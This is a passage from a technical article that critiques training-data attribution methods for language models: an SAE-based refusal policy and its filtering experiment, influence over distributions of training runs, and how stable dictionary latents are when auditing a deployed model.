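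An example can change the policy by altering how the model represents prompts, how likely it is to refuse them, or both. For instance, training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog pushed a latent for violent scenes towards refusal, along with one for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups.

The policy only roughly approximates the model's behaviour. It predicted refusals with 67.3% accuracy on a set of harmful prompts, where always guessing the more common outcome would score 62.6%. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%.

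Individual weights are hard to interpret. Many latents that detect harmful content have large negative weights, which Habibi and colleagues take as a sign that the model often complies with such requests. They have separate evidence for the latent about religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32% of the prompts that activated it most. But the regression has no intercept, and the latents' activations can't be negative. The policy's dividing line between refusal and compliance is at about −28, so the regression can't make realistic predictions without large negative weights. Some weights may be negative only for this reason.

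Habibi and colleagues summarise each example's influence as $\Delta W \cdot W$. This score is positive if the example pushes the weights further in their current direction, which does not necessarily make refusal more likely. For example, if the weights are $(-3, 1)$ and change by $(0.5, 0)$, the policy moves towards refusal, but the score is −1.5. Habibi and colleagues nevertheless treat a positive score as a push towards refusal when they use the score to flag unsuitable training examples.

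They tested the flags by fine-tuning the model on 100 refusals of harmful prompts and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones, with and without the flagged examples. One filter removed the 86 examples flagged by score, and the other removed 34 refusals that human reviewers had judged unsuitable after looking at the latents each refusal influenced most.

| Training examples | Accuracy on 200 judged responses | Harmful prompts refused | Average correctness on 5,000 prompts |
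|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.850 | 74% | 0.812 |
| All 200 | 0.795 | 97% | 0.843 |
| 114, after filtering by score | 0.800 | 96% | 0.842 |
| 166, after human review | 0.840 | 96% | 0.867 |

The last column uses the probability of "I can't" instead of a written response. Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200 examples, a difference of only nine responses, and the model without fine-tuning was still slightly more accurate. The review removed only refusals, leaving 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers. That change in balance could by itself make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Removing 34 random refusals would have been a useful control, and Habibi and colleagues say that such controls and more training seeds are still needed.

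SMDA still depends on a learned dictionary. All the results use one SAE, which Habibi and colleagues trained before the fine-tuning. Retraining it would give different latents, a different selection of 75, and different weights. The overall score might change less than the weights. If the new activations were a rotated version of the old ones, $X' = XR$, the new weights would be $W' = R^\top W$. The policy's predictions and $\Delta W \cdot W$ would stay the same, although the influence on each latent would change. However, two selections of 75 latents need not be related in this way.

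The weights vary even with a fixed SAE. Habibi and colleagues fitted the policy to three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, and the cosines between the resulting weights were only about 0.8. An analyst could avoid the dictionary by using the log-probability of "I can't" as the target, but would then lose SMDA's main advantage, which is that it indicates the latents through which an example affects refusal.

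### Distributions over runs

The target can also describe a whole set of training runs. Let $f_s$ be some score for the model trained with seed $s$, such as the induction score added up over all heads, and $I_s(z)$ the influence of document $z$ on it. Giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the score to about $f_s + \epsilon I_s(z)$. The average over seeds then changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}_s[I_s(z)]$, and the variance changes at the rate

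$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathrm{Var}_s\big[f_s + \epsilon I_s(z)\big]\Big|_{\epsilon = 0} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(f_s, I_s(z)\big).$$

A document widens the spread of scores across runs if it raises the score most in the runs where the score is already high. Suppose the score is 1 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half, and the document's influence is −1 in the first group and 1 in the second. Its average influence is zero, but the variance of the score increases at a rate of 2.

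Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest using this kind of influence to find examples whose removal would make training more repeatable. That could help a developer who wants a feature to form reliably, but the paper's experiments used only small networks. Estimating the covariance also takes many runs. With ten model seeds, as in *PolyPythias*, a document whose influence is unrelated to the score would typically still show a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative. In a ranking of a million documents, many of those at the top would be there by chance.

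A distributional target has to exist in every run. A functional score or a probe does, but a particular neuron or latent may not. An analyst might want to know which documents make a feature more likely to form at all, but the influence formula can't measure this directly. A run either contains a matching feature or doesn't, and a tiny change in one document's weight almost never changes that. A smoother substitute for this yes-or-no outcome would be the highest correlation between a reference neuron and any neuron in the new model.

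An auditor of one deployed model loses the part of the answer that belongs to that model. In the variance model, the average over seeds is $\mu(z)$, while the deployed model's own score is $\mu(z) + \alpha_m(z)$. Even if the auditor knew the average exactly, its correlation with the model's own scores would be

$$\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, this is 0.71, so half the variation in the model's own scores is missing. An auditor also usually can't retrain a deployed model several times.

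### Stability and specificity

Less specific targets tend to be more stable across seeds. In-context learning is easier to compare across models than induction, which is easier to compare than the behaviour of one head. *Embryology of a Language Model* notes a similar tension between wanting the same structure in every seed and wanting to detect meaningful differences between seeds.

Probes and functional tests also require someone to know in advance what to look for, whereas an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to label. For example, Paulo and Belrose found that one SAE on Pythia-160M had a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations and another did not. A functional test for legal citations in general would be easier to repeat, but it might miss this narrower pattern.

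Suppose a deployed model keeps inventing court cases, and an auditor finds a latent associated with this behavior that doesn't appear in other dictionary runs. The latent is still useful because its encoder direction is a fixed direction in this model's activations. The auditor can check that removing the latent reduces the invented citations, then publish the direction, the layer and the test passages so that others can repeat the attribution.

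The auditor would be claiming that these documents strengthen this direction in this model. That claim would not extend to other models trained on the same data or establish that the documents created the latent. The choice of direction may still matter if several directions reduce the invented citations about equally well. Training a few more dictionaries on the same model would provide alternative directions, and the auditor could report which documents rank highly for all of them.
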